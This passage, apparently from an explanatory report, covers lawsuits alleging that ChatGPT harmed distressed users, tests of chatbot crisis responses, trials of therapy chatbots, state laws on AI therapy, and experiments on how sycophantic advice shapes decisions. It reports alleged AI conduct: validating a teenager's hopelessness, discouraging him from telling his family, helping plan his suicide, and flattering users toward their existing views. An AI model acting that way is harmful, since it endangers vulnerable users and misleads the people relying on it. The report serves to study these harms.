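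Brooks's case doesn't settle the question. He had no history of mental illness, but he could have been vulnerable without knowing it, and he later worried that he had an undiagnosed disorder. The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote to him over three weeks, but not how he would have fared if ChatGPT had told him early on that the formula was wrong.

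## Chatbots and people in mental distress

Allan Brooks is now one of many people suing OpenAI over what ChatGPT wrote to them or to a relative. The most serious cases concern suicides. No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths or illnesses, so the accounts in these lawsuits are still allegations. Tests show how chatbots respond to people in crisis, and trials of chatbots built for therapy suggest that software can sometimes help.

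### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. It was the first prominent case of its kind against the company. The *First Amended Complaint*, a later version of the suit written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, describes how Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began confiding in it about his anxiety.

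The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated whatever Adam expressed, including his most hopeless thoughts. When he wrote that life was meaningless, it allegedly replied that this mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". They also allege that it drew him away from his family. After Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly told him that his brother knew only what Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything. When Adam later wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it. The Raines also accuse ChatGPT of helping him plan his death.

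The plaintiffs blame OpenAI's decisions as well as the chats. OpenAI's rules originally had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI replaced this refusal rule in May 2024, days before it launched GPT-4o, with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025 it allegedly loosened the rules again. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. The timing suggests that the looser rules increased his use, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might also have written more under the old rules.

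OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its answer that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he began using it. OpenAI also argued that he had bypassed the chatbot's warnings and broken its terms of use, and that he had reached out to people who, by his account, ignored him.

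In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the family said that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, and some of the 1,275 mentions may have been in messages that told him to get help. Neither count shows what ChatGPT said before and after a referral. A suggestion to call a crisis line is much less useful if, in the same conversation, the chatbot discourages the person from telling their family.

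Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter in judging whether ChatGPT caused his death, because he might have died even if he had never used it. But they don't show that the chats were harmless, since validating suicidal thoughts is most dangerous for someone with a history of them.

### What a clinician would do differently

Suppose a student tells a therapist that she has failed her exams, that nothing will get better and that her family would be relieved to be rid of her. The therapist would take her distress seriously, and might say that anyone would be shaken by failing, but would not agree that nothing will get better. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for depression, the therapist treats a thought like this as a claim to test. The therapist might ask what makes her think her family would be relieved, or whether she has felt this hopeless before and whether it passed.

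Supportive replies can easily blur the difference between accepting a feeling and accepting the conclusion a person draws from it. For example, "It makes sense that you're exhausted" accepts the feeling, while "It makes sense that you see no point" comes close to endorsing the conclusion.

Depression tends to make setbacks look permanent and good memories harder to recall, so what a depressed person tells a chatbot about their life often leaves out reasons for hope. A clinician expects these omissions and asks about them.

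The therapist would also ask the student directly whether she was thinking of suicide and whether she had a plan. If she was, they would agree on practical steps to keep her safe, including who she would contact when the thoughts got worse. The therapist would encourage her to tell someone she trusts, and could break confidentiality if her life was in danger. The therapist would notice if she missed her next appointment.

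Refusing to talk is not necessarily better than validation. Someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts for the first time may feel rejected by a refusal, and clinicians generally keep listening. So OpenAI's alleged instruction to let users feel heard was not wrong in itself. The Raines allege that ChatGPT failed Adam by listening for months without effectively challenging his hopelessness, and by discouraging him from letting his family know.

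### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

In November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more lawsuits in California. Four concerned suicides. In the other three, including Brooks's, the plaintiffs say that GPT-4o induced delusions. The survivors allege harms including debt, damaged reputations and involuntary commitment.

In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate these seven cases with Raine and four others (Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026)). Coordination lets one judge manage cases that raise similar questions, and it doesn't mean the court believes the allegations. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. There were about two dozen cases by July, when the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft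 chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The seven petitioners argue that ChatGPT's design was defective. They object to its stored memories of intimate details, its human-like manner, its sycophancy and its failure to challenge harmful beliefs.

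A central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product. Under strict product liability, even a careful company can be liable for a defective product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would generally have to prove that the company was negligent. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that a court in an earlier case against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, treated the chatbot as a product. That early ruling came from a federal court in Florida and does not bind the judge in San Francisco.

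A separate, related case in federal court concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, and alleges that ChatGPT played a role. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of the similar state proceedings, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Courthouse News reports that he accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. He ruled only on which court should hear the case and did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

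One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026 after conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026) that the chats led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT raised these ideas unprompted. The court has not tested this account, but if it is true, sycophancy is at most part of the explanation, because ChatGPT introduced the bleak ideas rather than just agreeing with them.

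### The states' lawsuits

Ten American states have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, and Oregon on 17 November.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent, and accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

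Because these claims are largely about misleading consumers, the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Oregon's attorney general said no specific incident in the state had prompted its suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Oregon wants stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion. It alleges that ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026, has protections that children can easily bypass and did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm.

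In response to the October suits, OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). News reports on these suits don't mention any ruling on whether the states are right.

### How chatbots respond to people in crisis

The lawsuits concern a small number of conversations that ended badly. Tests can measure how often a chatbot responds well, but they use invented users or selected conversations.

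In a study published in August 2025, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide, and thirteen clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions with the highest risk. For questions one level below, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. But Gemini also often declined to answer harmless questions, such as requests for statistics.

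These were single questions to models that have since been replaced. McBain told Fortune that conversations that start off innocuous "can evolve in various directions".

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) compared models with licensed therapists by giving both short statements from imaginary clients with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts and delusions. The therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, and the models less than 80%. Only 16 therapists took part, and they replied in writing to strangers, which is not how they normally work.

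In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people at the time, and would be about 1.8 million if the rate were the same among today's 1.2 billion weekly users. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harms.

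OpenAI also tested an update to GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It judged 91% of the new model's responses to meet its standards, compared with 77% for the version released that August. The conversations were deliberately hard, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often suicidal users get a bad answer. The standards are also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

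Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) is more informative about long conversations. It reports the share of appropriate responses in three tests: single messages that showed a clear risk, simulated conversations over several turns, and real conversations in which the tested model had to take over from an older model partway through.

| Model | Single messages | Simulated conversations | Taking over a real conversation |
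|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 98.6% | 86% | 70% |

All three models look almost perfect on single messages. The third test is much harder, probably because the model has to contradict earlier replies, as ChatGPT would have had to do with Brooks. Newer models did far better, but the best still handled more than a quarter of these conversations badly. Anthropic designed and scored these tests itself and has since released newer models.

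An independent study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, had less encouraging results. The researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, on 960 variations of cases written by clinicians. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of about half the emergencies, and it displayed its crisis support message inconsistently when a patient described suicidal thoughts.

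In the companies' own tests, newer models respond better to explicit statements of suicidal intent and handle long conversations better. The tests do not show whether better responses make people safer, because the users in them are invented and have no real outcomes to track.

### Trials of purpose-built therapy chatbots

Some chatbots built for therapy have reduced people's symptoms. The best-known trial is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Dartmouth College had spent years developing the chatbot, Therabot, which they trained on example conversations written with clinicians' help. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half could use Therabot for four weeks, and the other half went on a waiting list.

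After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among depressed participants given Therabot and 2.6 points among those on the waiting list, a substantial difference on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. Anxiety and concerns about eating and weight also improved more with Therabot, and the benefits were still there four weeks later. Participants used it for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

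The trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic, so it provides little evidence about the people in the lawsuits. Staff also monitored the conversations, a safeguard that ChatGPT users normally don't have. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. In total, they intervened about once for every four people who used Therabot.

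A chatbot can also easily do better than a waiting list, because people on the list get no attention and know they are missing out. In another trial, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues gave 540 adults with anxiety or depression either an app that used a language model to guide them through therapy exercises or a digital workbook with similar material. People used the app more often and for longer, but symptoms improved about equally in both groups. Much of the benefit of a therapy chatbot may therefore come from the exercises rather than the conversation.

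Human therapists did better than a chatbot in one direct comparison. Spytska (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, studied 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Anxiety fell by 45% to 50% with a therapist, depending on the scale, and by 30% to 35% with a chatbot. The chatbot still seems useful for someone who can't reach a therapist, although the study had no untreated group to show how many would have improved anyway.

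These results are not evidence that a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT treats depression. The trials tested particular products, with screened participants and staff on call. Therabot's makers trained it to follow established treatments, which include questioning a patient's hopeless thoughts. A general-purpose chatbot has to help with many kinds of tasks, and its training rewards replies that users like. It may still comfort someone who is lonely or stressed, and many users say it does.

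### Laws on AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois passed the first broad ban on AI therapy in the United States. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as analysing records. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Companies break the law if they offer AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

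Other states passed narrower laws in 2025. Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and it restricts what companies may do with users' data.

The Illinois law applies most clearly to an app that calls itself an AI therapist. It applies less clearly to a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy, even though people use it for much the same purpose. A ban could also take away a supervised product like Therabot while leaving people free to confide in an assistant that nobody has tested as a treatment.

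California took a different approach with a law on companion chatbots, which came into force in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, whether or not their makers call them therapy. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referring users to crisis services, and must remind users they know are minors to take breaks. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York has required similar procedures since November 2025. These laws address how a chatbot responds when a user mentions suicide, but they would do less about a chatbot that agrees with the user's hopeless thoughts for weeks beforehand.

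### When to contact a crisis line or a clinician

Anyone who is thinking about suicide, has hurt themselves or doesn't feel able to stay safe should contact a person, not a chatbot. In the United States and Canada, people can call or text 988 at any time. In the UK and Ireland, they can call Samaritans on 116 123. If someone is in immediate danger, they or the person with them should call the local emergency number, and nobody should leave them alone. People can seek help even if they aren't sure the situation is serious enough, and they shouldn't wait because a chatbot has reassured them.

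A doctor or therapist is the right person to ask about low mood or anxiety that lasts more than two weeks or makes it hard to work, eat or sleep. Some problems are more urgent, such as hearing voices, feeling watched, or hardly sleeping for days while full of energy and plans. People in these states often don't feel ill, so a friend's or relative's worry is a good reason to get help even if the chatbot's replies don't suggest a problem.

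It is also a warning sign if a person has come to confide only in a chatbot, or if the chatbot suggests keeping suicidal thoughts from family or friends. The person should tell someone they trust that same day. If they struggle to find the words, they can show the conversation instead.

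## Whether chatbot advice makes decisions worse on average

The lawsuits and Allan Brooks's story drew attention because something had gone badly wrong, so they can't show whether people who consult a chatbot usually decide better or worse than they would have alone. An experiment can show this if some people make the same decisions without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann ran a large experiment in 2026 that covered 30 kinds of decision. Their chatbot favoured whatever option people were already leaning towards, yet people's choices became slightly less extreme. Most of the experts they surveyed had expected choices to become more extreme, and there is a good theoretical argument for why they would.

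### How confirming examples mislead a rational person

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider an ideally rational person who weighs all evidence correctly and has no particular wish to be right. After seeing a little evidence, this person tells a chatbot which hypothesis they favour and asks for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the hypothesis and give examples drawn from the world as it is. With enough of them, the person would settle on the hypothesis that fits the world best. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives the examples one would expect if the person's hypothesis were true. The person doesn't know this and treats them as ordinary evidence.

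Suppose a café owner wants to know whether customers like a new menu. If they do, 80% of their comments will be favourable, and if they don't, 20% will be. After a few early remarks, the owner thinks there is a 60% chance that customers like it. If 100 owners are in this position, 60 tell the chatbot that customers like the menu and 40 say that customers don't, in proportion to that belief. The chatbot gives each owner one comment that fits what they said.

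Of the 60 owners whose customers like the menu, 48 get a favourable comment and 12 an unfavourable one. Of the 40 whose customers don't, 8 get a favourable comment and 32 an unfavourable one. An owner should therefore put the chance that customers like the menu at about 86% after a favourable comment and about 27% after an unfavourable one. Since 56 owners get a favourable comment and 44 an unfavourable one, the average estimate across all 100 is still exactly 60%.

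Batista and Griffiths prove this in general. Let p(h | d₀) be the person's belief in a hypothesis h after the early evidence d₀. The person states a hypothesis h*, picked with a probability equal to their belief in it, and the chatbot draws its example d₁ from p(d | h*). The person's new belief p(h | d₀, d₁), averaged over the hypotheses they might state and the examples the chatbot might give, equals their old belief p(h | d₀). Taken together, the chatbot's examples are what the person already expected to see, so they give the person no information about the world.

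Each owner still becomes more certain. An owner who keeps saying that customers like the menu will typically get eight favourable comments out of ten. Each favourable comment multiplies the odds by four and each unfavourable one divides them by four, so ten comments raise the odds from 1.5 to 1 to about 6,000 to 1. Owners who started with the opposite hypothesis become almost as sure of theirs. Each owner would have got the same comments whatever customers really thought.

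### Guessing a rule from 2-4-6

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. People often guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two", and then test it only with sequences that fit, such as 8-10-12. In Batista and Griffiths's version, the rule was that all three numbers were even.

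The experiment had 557 participants, who played three rounds with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence, stated what they thought the rule was, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the next two sequences. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot with different instructions:

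| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about which sequences to give | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With a fifth chatbot, which enthusiastically praised participants' thinking, 11.8% found the rule.

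People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, and they became slightly surer of their answers. Those who saw random sequences became much less sure, which was reasonable, since seven in ten of them still had the wrong rule.

Some of the other comparisons are weaker. Sequences that contradicted people's guesses did not lead to significantly more discoveries than sequences that fitted them. The researchers describe the ordinary chatbot as statistically equivalent to the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses, but their test allowed discovery rates to differ by up to about 12 percentage points, which is twice the ordinary chatbot's rate. Also, 16% of the random-sequence group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the two groups' ratings may come from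 somewhat different kinds of people.

The puzzle also differs from most advice because participants learned about the rule only from the sequences they were shown. Someone who asks about an investment gets facts and arguments too, some of which may go against what they hoped to hear.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann took their 30 tasks from an earlier study by other economists, so they could not pick ones that suited their argument. In one task, participants split $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund. In others, they estimated a tax bill or decided how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Each of about 1,500 American adults did ten of the tasks in March 2026, and most of the tasks could affect their pay.

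Participants read about each task and said which way they were leaning. In about a third of the tasks, chosen at random, they then decided without a chat. In the rest, they first talked for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Each version ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. Without a chatbot, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, with each group moving about 0.11 towards the other. If people had taken the slanted advice at face value, the gap should have widened.

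As a rough illustration, suppose people who lean towards shares would invest $650 of the $1,000 on their own, and people who lean towards savings would invest $350. An effect of average size would change these amounts to about $617 and $380.

One participant who leaned towards savings told the chatbot that a 15% fall in the fund would bother them. The chatbot agreed that savings suited them, but suggested putting perhaps 20% of the money in the fund. The participant invested $200. They might have done so anyway, but a suggestion like this can keep someone from going to an extreme even when the chatbot agrees with them.

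The two groups moved closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the change was at least marginally significant in ten. The clearest exception was the task about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, where the chatbot seemed to widen the gap between the groups.

The 0.22 figure probably overstates the effect. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as whether to cooperate with another player. A person who leans towards cooperating can change only by deciding not to, so a chatbot that made people's choices more random would also seem to narrow the gap between the two groups. When the researchers used how sure people were that each option was right, rather than their choices, the gap shrank by about 0.14 instead.

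The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science. About 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart, and only 10% predicted convergence as large as that seen in the experiment. The experts answered questions about sycophancy before making these predictions, which may have encouraged them to expect harm.

### Whether the choices were better

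People's choices can converge without getting better. Two people who differ in how much they mind losing money should invest differently, and advice that moved both towards the middle might suit neither. A chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would also make their choices converge.

The better evidence comes from the seven tasks that had a correct answer, such as the tax estimate. The ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors on these by 0.12 standard deviations, a modest improvement that supports Conlon and Schwardmann's view that people learned something useful. In the other 23 tasks, nobody can check the choices against a correct answer, so the researchers' conclusion that AI advice "tends to improve rather than harm judgment" is less certain there.

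People also became more confident that they had made the best decision, by 0.14 standard deviations in the tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the rest. Some extra confidence is appropriate if people became more accurate. In the tasks without a correct answer, it is impossible to tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

Some of the benefit could also come from extra time to think, since people without a chatbot went straight to their decision. People who chatted for longer did not converge more, but nearly all the chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes, so this is a weak test of that explanation. A better test would include a group that spent three minutes writing down its own reasons.

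### What more flattery did, and whether people wanted it

The more sycophantic chatbot had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. It was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that didn't. With this chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about as far apart as they did without advice.

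The extra flattery did, however, make people more confident that their initial leaning was right, which the ordinary chatbot had not done. Their accuracy may have improved a little, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the ordinary chatbot. The increase in confidence is the closest the experiment came to what Batista and Griffiths predict, but people's choices still did not become more extreme on average.

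Commercial models are less sycophantic than this version. The researchers tested 102 other models, including some from September 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1. None was as one-sided, and about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot. The main result therefore probably doesn't depend on the ordinary chatbot being unusually frank, although the researchers compared only the models' first replies.

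Companies might still add more flattery if users wanted it, but the participants did not seem to. The differences were tiny, but they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

In the *Science* experiments on personal disputes, people preferred an approving chatbot to one that told them they were in the wrong. People may like agreement better than condemnation without wanting more agreement than chatbots already give. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found roughly the level of agreement users prefer.

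### Whether users allow for flattery

Chatbot advice makes users less extreme, which is puzzling if chatbots slant it towards what users already think. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect the slant and correct for it. Suppose a chatbot would honestly rate a business plan 5 out of 10, but adds two points to please the user. A user who expects this subtracts two and gets back to 5. If the chatbot adds four points instead, the same user ends up at 7. So does a user who expects no flattery and gets the usual two points. On this account, flattery does harm when it exceeds what the user expects.

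This fits the weaker convergence with the more sycophantic chatbot. It also fits the finding that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and about 0.10 among less frequent users. Frequent users have had more chances to learn how much chatbots flatter. But they may also be better at asking questions, and they found the chats more useful. The researchers did not vary how much flattery people expected, so they can't separate these explanations.

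Other evidence suggests that people don't correct for flattery very well. In the *Science* experiments, participants rated the approving and disapproving chatbots as equally objective. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), the MIT-led study that modelled an ideally rational user, found that neither a warning about sycophancy nor a chatbot that never made false claims fully protected that user. A user who knows that flattery is possible still has to guess how much of a particular reply is flattery.

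Correcting for flattery also works only if the chatbot's answer depends partly on the facts. In Batista and Griffiths's derivation, the chatbot's examples depend only on what the user believes, but Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot also raised arguments against the user's leaning. This may be why its users became more accurate, while users of the ordinary chatbot in the number puzzle rarely found the rule.

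### Three minutes compared with weeks or months

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had little reason to defend their leanings, because they had formed them moments earlier about an unfamiliar task. In 86% of the chats, they opened with a message the researchers had written, so the chatbot usually started with a fair description of the decision. People with a real problem, such as a quarrel, write their own description and may leave out facts that count against them.

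Most of the tasks that involved moral or social concerns were games with small sums of money. On these tasks, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Both this effect and its difference from the effect on other tasks could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm in matters closer to a person's identity, such as politics and conflicts between groups.

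A three-minute chat also can't show the effects of weeks of agreement, as in Brooks's case. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a trial in which people talked to a chatbot repeatedly over a month. A single conversation had no measurable effect on emotional health, but over the month, people who had emotional conversations fared relatively worse. The trial measured health rather than the quality of decisions, but it shows that repeated chats can have an effect that a single chat doesn't.

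The evidence over longer periods is less reliable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being. The researchers adjusted for dropout, but it was high, at nearly two thirds of the original group. The link may also arise because people whose well-being is declining turn to chatbots more.

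None of this evidence covers decisions made in a crisis. It would be unethical to randomly give some people in severe distress a more sycophantic chatbot, so the average effect in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment does not show what might happen to them.

### People who followed a chatbot's personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and contacted them again two to three weeks later. Most participants discussed their own health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies and interests. Most of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

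About 76% of those who received personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 60% of the control group, whose conversations also produced suggestions. The share who followed the model's advice was 78% when it had information about the participant, such as their answers to questions about the problem, and 74% when it did not.

People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% still followed advice that a model had rated as especially consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers.

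Other evidence suggests that people don't always follow a chatbot's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice from AI when the reasons for it were poor. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, a chatbot's overall sycophancy was not related to whether people followed its advice, although an exploratory analysis linked flattery to following it more often.

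Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues describe this in one place as harm from the advice and in another as a temporary lift from talking about hobbies. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The share of people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had clearly worsened was also similar in both groups, at about 6% to 8%.

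People who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Someone who is ready to make changes may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is.

The trial can't show whether people made better or worse decisions. It had no group that went without a chatbot or talked to a human adviser, and well-being a few weeks later is an indirect measure of how good a decision was. A person who sensibly leaves a bad job may still feel worse until they find another.

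The researchers also replaced potentially harmful replies before participants could see them. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply. That rate is low, but people who use a chatbot at home don't have the researchers' filter, and many talk to it more than once.

### A medical trial in which good models did not help

A model that can produce the right answer may still fail to help the person who asks. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a response on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers compared their answers with doctors' answers.

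Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website.

Given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 33% of chatbot users named one, for example, about 46% of the control group would have. People with and without a chatbot chose the right level of care about equally often, in roughly 43% of cases.

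The models sometimes lacked the information they needed to apply what they knew. They mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

Participants then struggled to pick out the chatbots' correct suggestions. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark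 room.

These failures come mostly from users' incomplete accounts and from suggestions that users could not judge, and have little to do with flattery. Doctors deal with the first problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors already had the right diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after reading the referral letter and asking about the patient's history.

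The wording of an account also affects the advice. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a remark that family or friends had played down the symptoms changed the advice in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care.

The medical trial compared chatbot users with people who could search the web, while Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment compared them with people who went straight to their decision. A chatbot could therefore be better than no help but worse than a good website. Likewise, the executives who used ChatGPT to forecast Nvidia's share price looked worse partly because the comparison group had talked to colleagues.

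Bean and colleagues also repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Tests with simulated users, including many of those on delusional conversations, may therefore not reliably predict what happens with real people.

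The trial took place between August and October 2024, and newer models might do better. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on judging how urgently patients needed care. The models were right 70% of the time when the questions read like messages from patients and 64% when they read like exam questions. No people took part, so the tests didn't measure whether these models are better at getting a worried person to mention the symptom that matters.

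## How to check whether an assistant's agreement is warranted

Suppose a payroll manager wants to leave her job and start a bookkeeping service for restaurants. She describes the plan to a chatbot, and it approves. How much she learns from this depends on how often the chatbot approves of sound plans and how often it approves of unsound ones.

As a made-up example, suppose 40 out of 100 plans like hers are sound, and the chatbot approves of 90% of the sound plans and 80% of the unsound ones. It then approves of 36 sound plans and 48 unsound ones, so its approval raises the chance that her plan is sound from 40% to only 43% (36 out of 84). If it approved of 80% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones, its approval would raise the chance to 64%.

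Approval multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by the ratio of the two approval rates. The manager's odds start at 2 to 3. A chatbot with rates of 90% and 80% multiplies them by about 1.1, and one with rates of 80% and 30% by about 2.7. Making a chatbot harsher doesn't help if both rates fall in proportion:

| What the chatbot approves of | Chance the plan is sound after approval | Chance after disapproval |
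|---|---|---|
| 90% of sound plans, 80% of unsound ones | 43% | 25% |
| 45% of sound plans, 40% of unsound ones | 43% | 38% |
| 80% of sound plans, 30% of unsound ones | 64% | 16% |

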